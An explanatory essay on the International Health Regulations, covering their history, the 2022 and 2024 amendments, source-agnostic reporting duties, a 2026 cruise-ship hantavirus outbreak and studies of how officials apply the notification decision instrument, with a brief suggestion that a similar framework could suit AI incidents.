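# The International Health Regulations as a model for governing threats that no state directs, from pathogens to AI systems

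## What the International Health Regulations are and how they bind states

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on disease outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders. They require governments to watch for such events, report serious ones to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing them, and maintain the laboratories, staff and plans needed to do so. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the present version in 2005 and last amended it in 2024. WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, lists 196 States Parties (the states that the rules bind), of which 194 are WHO members. Palestine joined in December 2025, bringing the total to 197.

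### Quarantine by treaty

France convened the first International Sanitary Conference in Paris in 1851. Cholera had been spreading through Europe for two decades, and the French government wanted one standard to replace quarantine rules that differed from port to port. Thirteen more conferences followed, the last in 1938. According to *An Awkward Fit*, a history of international health politics, they aimed to contain a few well-defined diseases, mostly moving from Asia to Europe and North America, through prompt reporting and quarantine that each state would carry out itself. Delegates adopted the first convention only in 1892, and further ones in 1903, 1912 and 1926. The work had a permanent office from 1907, the Office International d'Hygiène Publique.

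The weak point of each convention was that it needed formal ratification. Richards, in *The Port Health Service*, recalled that ratification always took years, that governments sometimes went back on points they had agreed, and that national sanitary codes still differed widely after the Second World War.

### Silence counts as consent

WHO's Constitution (1946) gives the World Health Assembly two ways to make binding law, one quicker than the other. The slower way is to adopt a convention under Articles 19 and 20, which requires a two-thirds vote. A convention binds a member only once that member accepts it through its own constitutional process, so a government that does nothing is not bound. Members must take up the question of acceptance within eighteen months and give reasons if they decline.

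Under Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO Constitution, the World Health Assembly can adopt regulations that bind member states unless they opt out. The regulations can cover five technical subjects, the first of which is quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease. They come into force for every member after due notice, except for members that reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline. A state that enters a reservation exempts itself from part of the text and accepts the rest.

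The IHR have used this second route from the start. The 1969 version, as printed in the East German law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975), already allowed states to reject the regulations or enter reservations. The present version adds a requirement that reservations be compatible with the object and purpose of the regulations. If a third of the other states object to a reservation and the reserving state will not withdraw it, the matter goes to the Assembly, which can refuse the reservation by majority vote.

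This form gives the Regulations near-universal coverage from a known date, which the old conventions never had. But it also means a country can acquire new international duties without a vote in its parliament, and several governments have since rejected amendments simply to gain time for such a vote.

### Six diseases, then three

The Assembly first used the power against epidemics in 1951, when it adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 it renamed them the International Health Regulations. The list of diseases shrank over the following years, though accounts differ on the stages. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* lists all six diseases in the 1969 text, while *Global health security and the International Health Regulations* (Andrus, Aguilera and colleagues,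 2010) gives the older list as smallpox, plague, cholera and yellow fever. Smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s, and after the amendments of 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained.

So the regulations did not require a government to report an outbreak of viral haemorrhagic fever to WHO. In 1995, the Assembly asked WHO's staff to draft a revision (Hardiman, 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*).

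Eight years later the revision was still unfinished, and the legal scholar David Fidler doubted that it was worth finishing. In *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* (2003), he thought the traditional approach might be moribund. He expected states to refuse any binding minimum standard for their own disease surveillance. He also saw little point in giving WHO a new power to issue recommendations, since it already had one under Article 23 of its Constitution. WHO seemed to be managing without new rules, as its outbreak network had verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries between July 1998 and August 2001.

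The SARS epidemic of 2003 pushed the revision forward. The Assembly adopted the rewritten regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007. Fidler, who had pronounced the old approach dead three years earlier, co-wrote an article that called the new text a radical departure. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, singled out the change of scope as possibly the most important advance for surveillance. States now had to assess any event that might become an international emergency, whether or not the disease had a name. Andrus and colleagues describe a second shift, from stopping disease at the border to containing it at its source.

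Fidler's 2003 forecasts about the revised Regulations were partly right. He was wrong about standards, because the 2005 text obliges every State Party to build core capacities, meaning the ability to detect, assess, report and respond to health events. Most states had until June 2012 to do this, with possible extensions to 2016. He was right about recommendations, which remained advice. He had also warned that standards would be empty unless rich countries paid for poorer ones to meet them. The 2005 text only partly addressed this concern. As Baker and Fidler point out, WHO must help states build their capacities, but the provision sets aside no WHO money for this.

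### The amendments of 2022 and 2024

For fifteen years states made only one change to the 2005 text, a technical amendment in 2014 on how long a yellow fever vaccination lasts. COVID-19 made them more willing to amend it. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of amendments, but in May the Assembly could agree only on the part about timetables. It cut the period for rejecting a future amendment from 18 months to 10, and the wait before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12. The old timetable still applied to this change, so WHO gave states until 1 December 2023 to reject it, and it took effect on 31 May 2024.

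On 1 June 2024, the Assembly adopted the substantive amendments by consensus. States had submitted more than 300 proposals, and far fewer were adopted. The Assembly created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which applies only to communicable diseases. It added equity and solidarity to the principles of the regulations, tasked WHO with easing access to vaccines and other health products during an emergency, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding, but did not create a new fund. A proposal for an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency failed.

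WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) opened the period for rejecting the amendments on 19 September 2024. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Four states had rejected the 2022 timetable and kept the old one, which gave them until 19 March 2026 to object. WHO set 19 September 2026 as the date the amendments would take effect for any of the four that did not object. Because some states had rejected earlier or current amendments, three versions of the regulations were in force when the new text took effect. By WHO's count, the new text applied to 182 of the 196 States Parties. States that had rejected only the 2024 amendments kept the text as amended in 2022, and the four that had rejected the 2022 timetable kept the text as it stood before that change.

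### Two purposes in one article

Article 2 says the Regulations exist to prevent, prepare for, protect against, control and respond to the international spread of disease. It also requires that the response match the health risk and "avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade."

The aim of protecting health without needlessly disrupting traffic is older than WHO. The delegates of 1851 met both because cholera was killing people and because quarantine was hurting commerce, and Fidler quotes the aim of the pre-2005 regulations as "maximum protection" against disease with "minimum interference with world traffic". The 1969 text pursued this aim by fixing the most that a state could do to travellers and goods on account of each listed disease. States exceeded those limits anyway, and a fixed limit makes little sense for a disease nobody has seen before, so the present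 text uses a test instead. A state may go beyond WHO's advice, but Article 43 requires it to base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence, and to choose nothing more restrictive of traffic than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. WHO's Director-General must consider the same comparison before recommending anything.

### Who acts, and what WHO cannot do

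States Parties have most of the duties under the Regulations. Each must designate a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's urgent messages to WHO. WHO keeps its own contact points, also reachable at all times, to receive those messages. The 2024 amendments added a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country carries out the Regulations, and a state may give both jobs to one body.

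The Director-General, whom the Assembly appoints, makes the final decision on whether an event is an international emergency. To advise on each decision, he or she convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts from a standing roster, to which every State Party may have one person appointed. A separate Review Committee advises on how well the regulations work and on amendments, which only the Assembly can adopt.

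WHO cannot send a team into a country without its consent. Its Constitution allows it to give emergency aid only "upon the request or acceptance of governments". Under the IHR, WHO must offer to help assess a dangerous event, but the state may decline. If the state declines and the risk is grave enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows while continuing to urge the government to accept.

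WHO also cannot order a lockdown, a border closure or a vaccination campaign. In July 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services rejected the 2024 amendments, saying they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told FactCheck.org that this was "entirely untrue" (*RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*, 2025). Gostin helped draft the amendments and so has a stake in them, but the text supports him, since Article 1 defines both kinds of WHO recommendation, temporary and standing, as "non-binding advice".

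Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, also argued that countries would find many of the amendments hard to resist, even though he granted that they are non-binding in form. The argument has some merit. Ayelet Berman, a health law scholar at the National University of Singapore, told FactCheck.org that a government that ignores a recommendation may face international scrutiny and a political backlash. But the experience of COVID-19 suggests that governments can resist when they want to do more than WHO advises. Gian Luca Burci of the Geneva Graduate Institute recalled that several states closed their borders completely or imposed mass lockdowns while WHO was recommending neither. This is weaker evidence that a small, aid-dependent state could do less than WHO advises.

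The regulations contain no penalties, and WHO cannot fine states that break them. States that disagree over the regulations should negotiate and may go to arbitration, but arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it in advance. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Assembly. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all States Parties to help with implementation, which the negotiators deliberately described as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". The closest thing to a sanction is in Article 7 of the WHO Constitution, which lets the Assembly suspend a member's vote and services for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances".

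### From a sick patient to a recommendation

Suppose doctors in a provincial hospital see more pneumonia deaths than expected for the time of year. The IHR require the state to have people in place to notice this, take first control measures and report it upward at once. When an urgent report reaches the national level, officials have 48 hours to assess it with the decision instrument, a flowchart annexed to the regulations. If the event qualifies, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, and the government must keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and other details. If WHO hears of the deaths from another source first, it asks the government to confirm or deny the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

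WHO then makes its own assessment and offers help. If the Director-General believes that the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm under the IHR, he or she consults the affected state, and the two have 48 hours to agree. If they do not, the state may present its case to the Emergency Committee, the committee gives its view, and the Director-General decides. Since the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also decide whether a PHEIC amounts to a pandemic emergency.

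The declaration comes with temporary recommendations for the affected state, other states, or both. They might advise screening travellers on departure, tracing contacts or leaving borders open, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Each government decides whether to follow them. A government that goes further than WHO advised and delays travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must tell WHO within 48 hours of introducing the measure, give its health reasons, and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask it to reconsider.

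## Duties that depend on where an event happens, not on who caused it

If a provincial hospital sees a run of strange pneumonia deaths, the country's government must make the same report to WHO whether the patients caught a virus from an animal, caught it from a laboratory worker who had an accident, or were infected by a deliberate release. The duty to report is source-agnostic, so it applies even when nobody knows the cause.

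### Agents, governments and people who misuse things

An agent-borne threat is a danger whose immediate cause spreads or acts by itself, with no state directing it. A virus is the standard example, and "agent" here has its medical sense of something that causes disease. An act of a state, such as one army shelling another, is different because a government chooses it and can order it stopped, so diplomats know whom to talk to. In misuse, a person or group uses something dangerous as a tool, as when someone poisons a reservoir, and the police can usually end the danger by arresting the culprit. But if someone releases a virus that starts an epidemic, it keeps spreading after that person has gone to prison.

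One case can involve more than one of these. A terrorist who releases smallpox commits misuse, and the outbreak that follows is agent-borne. An outbreak is also agent-borne if the strain leaks accidentally from a government's weapons laboratory. The classification depends on what drives the harm now. The IHR also cover illness from chemicals and radiation, which are not agent-borne because they do not multiply in the people they harm.

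Rules against hostile acts need a way to catch governments that cheat, so they treat a government as a suspect and its statements as claims to verify. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, inspectors check whether a state is diverting material to weapons. When a disease breaks out, the government of the place is usually a victim, and it is also the best source of information because its doctors see the patients. It may also be at fault, through carelessness or worse, but rules that treated it mainly as a suspect would risk losing that information. The duties in the IHR therefore depend on what is happening in a state's territory, and questions of intent are left to other bodies.

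### What the articles cover

Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, as the World Health Assembly adopted them in 2005, defines disease as "an illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source", that could do people significant harm. It defines an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for ...". Because an event need only create a potential for disease, a government may have to report a missing vial of virus to WHO before anyone is ill.

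Article 6 requires each state to assess "events occurring within its territory" and notify WHO of any that may amount to an international emergency. This duty applies regardless of the patients' nationality or who owns the laboratory or farm where the event began. The state has to address the cause only in its follow-up reports, which must give the "source and type of the risk" if possible.

Under Article 7, a state with evidence of an "unexpected or unusual" event on its territory must give WHO all relevant public health information if the event may amount to an international emergency. This duty again applies "irrespective of origin or source". It seems to repeat Article 6 and makes sense only in light of how governments negotiated it.

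Article 9(2) requires a state to tell WHO, "as far as practicable", within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a health risk outside its territory, if the risk appears in imported or exported human cases, contaminated goods, or insects and other animals that carry the infection. If a government hides an outbreak, any foreign hospital that diagnoses one of its travellers may therefore trigger another state's duty to report it. But a state that learns of a hidden outbreak only from intercepted messages or satellite images has no duty to report under this provision, because no case, animal or shipment has crossed a border.

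The 2024 amendments made one small edit in the same spirit. Under the old Article 12, the Director-General consulted the state where an event "arises" before declaring an emergency. The amended text that WHO circulated replaces "arises", which could be read as referring to the place of origin, with "is occurring", which refers to wherever the patients are.

### How deliberate release dropped out of the text

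Governments discussed the revision in November 2004, and on 24 January 2005 the chair of the negotiations circulated a compromise draft, WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005). Square brackets marked the passages that needed more discussion, including a separate Article 45 on suspected intentional release. The chair had left out proposals on which agreement was clearly impossible, so the brackets suggest that governments disagreed about Article 45 but might still reach agreement. The draft does not record each government's position.

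Parts of the draft already applied regardless of an event's cause. Under a note to the notification flowchart, states were to use it "irrespective of etiology" (cause), and the flowchart listed a known or suspected "intentional or accidental release" among the signs of an unexpected event. It was still undecided whether deliberate release should also have its own article, with its own conditions. Four months later, the Assembly adopted Article 7 rather than a separate article on deliberate release.

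| | Draft Article 45, January 2005 | Article 7, May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence of an intentional release of a biological, chemical or radionuclear agent | Evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency |
| Exception | Sharing had to be consistent with security and law enforcement requirements | None |
| What the state owes WHO | Public health information, materials and samples | Public health information |

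The adopted version is better than the draft in two ways. Under the draft, the duty would have begun only once a government had evidence of intent, which is among the hardest things to establish in the first days. The government could then have withheld information on security grounds in the cases where it would most want to. Under Article 7, a state must give WHO the facts about a bioterrorist attack but doesn't have to call it one, and WHO never has to decide whether an attack took place.

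Negotiators who worried about security still got a sentence added to the definition of "health measure" that excludes "law enforcement or security measures", which keeps police work outside the limits that the Regulations place on health measures. A government can also argue that what its detectives know about a suspect is not "public health information". Negotiators also removed the article's duty to hand over samples. Governments were still arguing over samples two decades later. According to Think Global Health's *Hantavirus Outbreak Tests Global Health Law Amid WHO Crisis*, they failed to finish an annex on sharing pathogens in time for the May 2026 Assembly, so the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty they had adopted in 2025, could not yet be signed.

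### Reasons to leave the cause out

The argument for duties that don't depend on the cause has three premises: nobody knows the cause when an outbreak starts, most of the response is the same whatever the cause, and governments that fear blame report late. If all three are true, a rule that depended on the cause would lead to fewer and later reports, with little benefit.

The easiest premise to defend is that the cause of an event is often unknown early on. Doctors see symptoms first, a laboratory may take weeks to name the virus, and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19 years after it appeared. But laboratory staff who have had an accident may know the cause at once, and so would the officials behind a secret weapons programme. The cause is then the most useful fact they have. Although the duty to report does not depend on it, the Regulations still require a state to report the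 source where possible and share all relevant public health information. A government that knew of a leak and reported only "unexplained pneumonia" would be in breach, though proving that it knew would be very hard.

In the first days of an outbreak, the response is much the same whatever the cause. Health workers can isolate the sick, trace their contacts and warn other countries without knowing where the virus came from. The cause soon matters more. Someone who has released a pathogen once may do it again in another city, so the police need to find that person and preserve evidence. The strain may also have been altered to resist treatment. A natural source matters as well, because infected animals go on infecting people until someone finds them. The IHR deal with this by passing some of the work to other organisations. If a notification falls within the field of the International Atomic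 Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, WHO must inform the agency immediately. The 2024 amendments extended this rule to other intergovernmental organisations, but it helps only where a competent organisation exists.

Blame plausibly deters reporting. If notifying WHO meant admitting fault, officials would wait until they were certain, and lawyers would review every draft. But governments also suffer for reporting when nobody blames them. When Botswana and South Africa reported the omicron variant of COVID-19, other countries responded with travel restrictions, according to Think Global Health. Those restrictions punished them for where the variant was found. Removing fault from the duty to report does not prevent this, and basing the duty on territory may make the problem slightly worse, since the first official report ties a country's name to the outbreak.

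A more general worry is that a duty that applies regardless of fault may weaken the incentive to prevent outbreaks. A government whose laboratory leaked a virus through negligence owes WHO the same report as one whose villagers caught a virus from bats, and the IHR penalise neither. The regulations may therefore give governments no reason to spend money on laboratory safety.

The usual answer is to separate reporting from liability and settle fault under other law, as shipping does. Clyde & Co's *When Illness Goes Offshore* (2026) argues that quarantines and port refusals "reflect state precautions, not carrier negligence", and that illness on board does not by itself shift the burden of proof. The distinction is sound, although one would expect an article about defending such claims to draw it. A passenger can still sue the shipping company and try to prove negligence. The approach works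 rather badly between governments, because a state harmed by another state's leak needs that state's consent to go to arbitration under the IHR.

The duty to build core capacities fills a small part of the gap because the 2024 amendments extended it to prevention. A state that neglects these capacities violates the Regulations even if no outbreak follows. But the articles on notification set no safety standard for laboratories, and a duty to report cannot substitute for one.

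### A leak, an attack and a lost province

A laboratory escape is covered because it is an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and the state where it happens must report it if it may become an international emergency. But the government may not know about the escape if the only people who do are a few technicians, who may fear for their jobs. Unless national law requires them to tell the government, it may not learn of the escape in order to assess it.

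The duty to report falls on the affected country even when a pathogen is released deliberately. If one country attacks another with a pathogen, the victim must notify WHO because the outbreak is on its territory. The attacker has no duty under Article 6 unless the disease spreads to its own territory. This makes sense because the rule is meant to get information out quickly, and the victim is the one with the patients. Other treaties forbid biological attacks. The rule makes less sense when a government releases a pathogen on its own soil, because that government would have to report the outbreak and would be very unlikely to do so.

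Reporting is even harder in territory that a government does not control. Article 6 applies to events within a state's territory and makes no exception for a province that rebels hold, so the government must report on hospitals that its officials cannot enter. The armed group that runs those hospitals is not a State Party and has no duty under the Regulations to report to WHO. WHO may hear from aid workers, but it must ask the government for confirmation, and the government may know less than they do. Neighbouring states may be more useful, since Article 9(2) requires them to report cases that cross the border. The 2024 amendments require states to maintain their capacity to respond "in fragile and humanitarian settings", but they do not specify how a government can maintain a laboratory in a town it no longer controls.

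### A ship with hantavirus

In April 2026 an outbreak began on the MV Hondius, a Dutch-flagged expedition ship crossing the South Atlantic, largely outside any state's territory. The ship had left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April. WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026) gives the sequence of events. A man on board developed a fever on 6 April and died on 11 April, and nobody tested him for an infection. On 24 April the crew took his body ashore at Saint Helena, a British territory. A woman who had been in close contact with him also went ashore there, already ill, flew to Johannesburg the next day and died on 26 April. A third patient reached a South African hospital from Ascension Island, also British, on 27 April. On 2 May a South African laboratory found that he had hantavirus, a group of viruses that people usually catch from rodents. It turned out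 to be Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass from person to person.

The United Kingdom notified WHO that same day, 21 days after the first death. By then other passengers had left the ship at Saint Helena and travelled to a dozen countries, including Canada and Singapore, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Hantavirus at Sea* (2026).

The event had links to several states. The first patient had travelled in Argentina before boarding. The ship flew the Dutch flag, which gives the Netherlands jurisdiction over it on the high seas but does not make it Dutch territory. The United Kingdom had a body and a sick passenger on Saint Helena, which was enough to create a duty under Article 6. South Africa had imported cases, which fall under Article 9(2). This overlap is useful because a report from any one of these governments was enough to alert WHO, and the British report did not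 imply that Britain had caused the event.

Most of the three-week delay was probably due to the first patient's symptoms rather than confusion over jurisdiction. Before his breathing failed, he had a fever, a headache and mild diarrhoea, which could have had many causes. A clear duty on the flag state would have changed little until someone suspected an unusual infection.

Which state had to take the ship in also depended on where the ship was. Under the IHR, a state may not turn a ship away on health grounds unless the port cannot cope. Cape Verde refused to let the Hondius dock, and Think Global Health judges that this exception probably applied because the country's health system is weak. Spain received the ship in Tenerife on 10 May, although the president of the Canary Islands had objected. IE University's *Hantavirus, the WHO, Humanity and Maritime Law* reaches a similar conclusion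 on different grounds, arguing that every state able to help people in mortal danger at sea has a duty to do so, whatever flag their ship flies.

Health authorities responded to the hantavirus outbreak before investigators had established its origin. By 22 May, WHO (2026) reported, they had identified more than 600 contacts across 32 countries, territories and areas, and national focal points had exchanged nearly 1,000 messages about passengers and crew. The working hypothesis was still that the first patient caught the virus on land before he boarded. Investigators had ruled out Chile as the place of infection because his stay there ended too long before he fell ill. On 2 July, WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) reported that the outbreak was contained, with 13 cases and three deaths.

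In WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world’s health* (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said the episode showed why the Regulations exist and how they work. It does show that governments can run a large response without knowing the source, but it was a fairly easy test. The virus spreads poorly between people, and by late May WHO estimated that each case was infecting 0.7 others on average. Also, no government was accused of anything. Argentina, which had announced that it was leaving WHO, still sent other countries the passenger lists. A government that suspected one of its own laboratories might have been slower to help.

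### Can a government's policy be an emergency?

In March 2026 Matthew Herder, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada, and three co-authors argued in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that US policies were themselves a PHEIC, which takes the source-agnostic idea about as far as it can go. The University of Ottawa's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy* lists the policies they meant, including halting most foreign aid, cutting funding for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, leaving WHO, and changing the childhood vaccination schedule.

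Their legal argument starts from the definition of a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease. The key step, as the Royal Society of Canada summarises it, is that an event need not be an outbreak, because the IHR also count an occurrence that "creates a potential for disease". They say the American decisions have greatly raised the risk of outbreaks abroad and conclude that the test is met. They think a declaration could bring in money and encourage compulsory licensing, where a government lets other firms make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. But they concede that WHO has never declared a PHEIC over one country's political actions, and that doing so might provoke Washington further.

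The text of the Regulations gives some support to the view that budget decisions can count as an event, because the phrase "irrespective of origin or source" contains no exception for politics. But a year of budget decisions across many programmes is hard to describe as a single "occurrence", the word the Regulations use, and if it counts, then so might a war, or any large country's failure to vaccinate its children. Article 3 also affirms the sovereign right of states to legislate on health, although it adds that they should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they do so.

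The proposal also fits badly with rules based on territory. The new infections would mostly occur in the countries that had lost the aid, so the United States might not be the state that the Director-General has to consult. The proposal also depends on assigning blame, which the drafters of the 2005 regulations took care to avoid. If malaria surged in a country that had lost its funding, the Director-General could declare an emergency over the malaria without mentioning the United States. Herder and his co-authors would reply that this means waiting until people are already sick.

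## How an outbreak is detected and notified

Before a government can notify WHO of an outbreak, someone has to notice it, and the news has to travel from a clinic to the capital. The deadlines in the Regulations cover only the end of this process. Annex 1 lists what a country must be able to do at each stage, and Annex 2 contains the decision instrument.

### From the clinic to Geneva

Under Annex 1, if a country has a regional tier of health administration, regional officials confirm a clinic's report and assess it at once. They pass it to the national level if they judge it urgent, based on how serious or unusual the event is and how easily it could spread.

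National officials have 48 hours to assess an event, counted from when an urgent report reaches them rather than from the first patient, and 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the rule as a duty to report within 72 hours of detection, which is the sum of the two periods. That is right only if national officials receive the report as soon as a clinic detects the event.

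In a hypothetical outbreak, a trader in a border town develops a fever on 1 March. A clinic treats him for malaria on 6 March, and he dies on 10 March. His wife and two nurses who cared for him fall ill over the following week. On 18 March a doctor notices that several patients are bleeding from the gums and calls the regional health office, which sends a team that counts eight cases. The team's report reaches the capital on the evening of 20 March. National officials finish their assessment on 22 March, and the focal point e-mails WHO on 23 March. The government has met both deadlines, but WHO learns of the outbreak 22 days after it began.

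Delays in real outbreaks can be that long, as with the hantavirus on the Hondius, or longer. In West Africa, doctors misdiagnosed Ebola for months after the outbreak began in 2013, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. A deadline that starts with an official assessment does not shorten the time it takes to recognise the disease.

Once a laboratory has a result, the official report can follow within a day. *Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo* describes how a German laboratory told WHO and the national authorities on the night of 9 March 2016 that a man who had worked at a hospital in Togo had Lassa fever. Germany's focal point sent the official report the next day to WHO's European office and to the focal points of Togo and the United States. By then a surgeon who had treated the man in Togo had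 also become infected. He flew to the United States for treatment on 12 March and tested positive a day later.

At WHO, a contact point in the regional office usually receives the message. Staff then verify the event and make a rapid risk assessment, according to Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*. They can share what they know with all focal points on a secure website. Unless the notifying state agrees, however, Article 11 bars WHO from making the information generally available to other states until certain conditions apply, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that the country cannot contain the disease.

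### Two lists and four questions

The decision instrument first lists four diseases serious enough that a state must notify WHO of even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

Officials must always assess outbreaks of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. The same applies to diseases of special national or regional concern; the annex's examples are dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. These diseases can do serious harm and cross borders quickly, but some are always present in many countries, so a case does not automatically require notification.

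Any other event of potential international concern goes through the same assessment, even if its cause is unknown. The 2024 amendments specifically mention clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 was first noticed. They did not add COVID-19 to the list of diseases that states must always notify.

The assessment consists of four questions, and two "yes" answers oblige the state to notify.

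| Question | What points to "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place and time; a pathogen that could cause an epidemic; infected health workers; treatments that fail; a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause or route of infection; more severe illness than expected; the wrong season or area; a disease that the country had eliminated or never reported |
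| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad; a patient who recently travelled or had close contact with travellers; heavy international traffic with weak health controls |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past; suspect food or goods that have crossed a border; a busy tourist area; enquiries from foreign officials or international media |

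These examples, which WHO calls non-binding, contain no thresholds, so officials have to decide how many deaths are too many for a given town in a given month.

The question about restrictions differs from the others because it asks a government to predict how other governments will behave. A "yes" to it counts as much as a "yes" to any other question, so a country that expects its neighbours to close their borders has an additional formal reason to notify. In practice, the same expectation is a reason to keep quiet. None of the answers depends on who was to blame, which is one reason a similar form might suit incidents involving AI systems.

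### Eight cases in a border town

On 20 March, officials in the invented outbreak know that eight people, two of them nurses, have had a haemorrhagic fever and that three have died. Tests for malaria are negative, and the country has never reported Ebola, Lassa or Marburg. Traders from across the border come to the town's weekly market.

- **Serious impact?** Yes. Three of the eight patients have died and health workers are ill.
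- **Unusual or unexpected?** Yes. The cause is unknown, and nobody has recorded such a disease in the country before. The government now has to notify, whatever the remaining answers are.
- **International spread?** Yes. The first patient did business with foreign traders in the month before he fell ill.
- **Restrictions?** Yes. Other countries have restricted travel during past Ebola outbreaks.

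In a second case, a border town again has eight patients, but Lassa fever returns there every year and a laboratory has confirmed it in all eight. Eight cases is normal for March. All the patients are recovering, no health worker is infected, and the hospital needs no help. The patients are farmers who have neither crossed the border nor met anyone who has. The neighbouring country also has Lassa fever and has never restricted traffic because of it. A cautious official might still answer "yes" on serious impact, since Lassa can kill and can spread in hospitals. The other three answers are "no", so the government need not notify at this stage, though it must reassess when it learns more.

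That result could easily change. If one farmer turns out to have sold vegetables to foreign traders the week before he fell ill, the answer on international spread may become a second "yes". The answer on restrictions may also become "yes" if a foreign television station calls the health ministry about the outbreak, even though nothing about the disease has changed. It is reasonable to count foreign media interest, since WHO can reassure other governments only about an outbreak it has heard of.

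A government that decides not to notify WHO of an event can still consult it under Article 8, with the same limits on what WHO may pass on. The 2024 amendments changed the article's wording from a state "may" keep WHO advised of such events to "should".

### Do officials agree on the answers?

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether countries would classify the same event the same way. They sent short descriptions of ten invented events to 193 focal points, and 142 replied. Seven international experts judged the events separately, and any answer that at least five of them gave became the standard. The experts judged five events notifiable and four not notifiable. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

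The median focal point recognised four of the five notifiable events but ruled out only two of the four non-notifiable events. Most agreed on clear cases, such as a pneumonia that had killed health workers. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue, because the annex does not specify how large a rise must be to count as serious.

The rule was also ignored at least once by 64% of focal points, who reached a decision that did not follow from their own four answers. Overall, respondents leaned towards not notifying. Excluding a polio case that did not require the four questions, they found two or more criteria met in 71% of assessments but judged the event notifiable in only 66%.

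In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the Regulations' decision instrument on 175 past events involving new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections. One investigator applied the instrument using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The instrument flagged 44 of the 46 events that had been of concern, a sensitivity of 95.6%. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, so its specificity was 38% and only about one in three flagged events had been of concern. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only about half the time.

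Accepting some false alarms is reasonable for an early warning system, because a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary notification to WHO. Edelstein and colleagues add that false alarms would become a burden if governments notified more often. But both studies tested people at their desks with nothing at stake, and Haustein and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have said "notify" because it seemed the more acceptable answer.

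Officials outside such studies may not use the instrument at all. In 2009, only 25% of the US state epidemiologists who answered a survey reported using WHO's algorithm to assess risks, according to *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect that the causes were weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and politics, because focal points did well on notifiable events in the test.

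*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) later supported these findings. It was sent to all 196 focal points in October and November 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, and 121 replied. Nearly all said they knew how to reach WHO and had the expertise to discuss an event. But over 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before they could notify, and 41% said that a lack of authority affected how promptly they did so. 53% said the same of worry about what WHO would do with the information, and 33% of worry about tourism or trade.

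Of the focal points, 69% said they usually notified WHO 24 to 48 hours after determining that an event was notifiable, and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours, so most reported notifying at or beyond it. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share could well be higher, since respondents were being asked to admit a breach.

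### How long outbreaks stay hidden

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, reconstructed the timing of 347 outbreaks reported in WHO's public bulletin. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to a public announcement, and 49 days to a published WHO report. WHO may have received a confidential notification well before it published, so the 49 days do not measure how late governments were. Discovery took a median of 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific.

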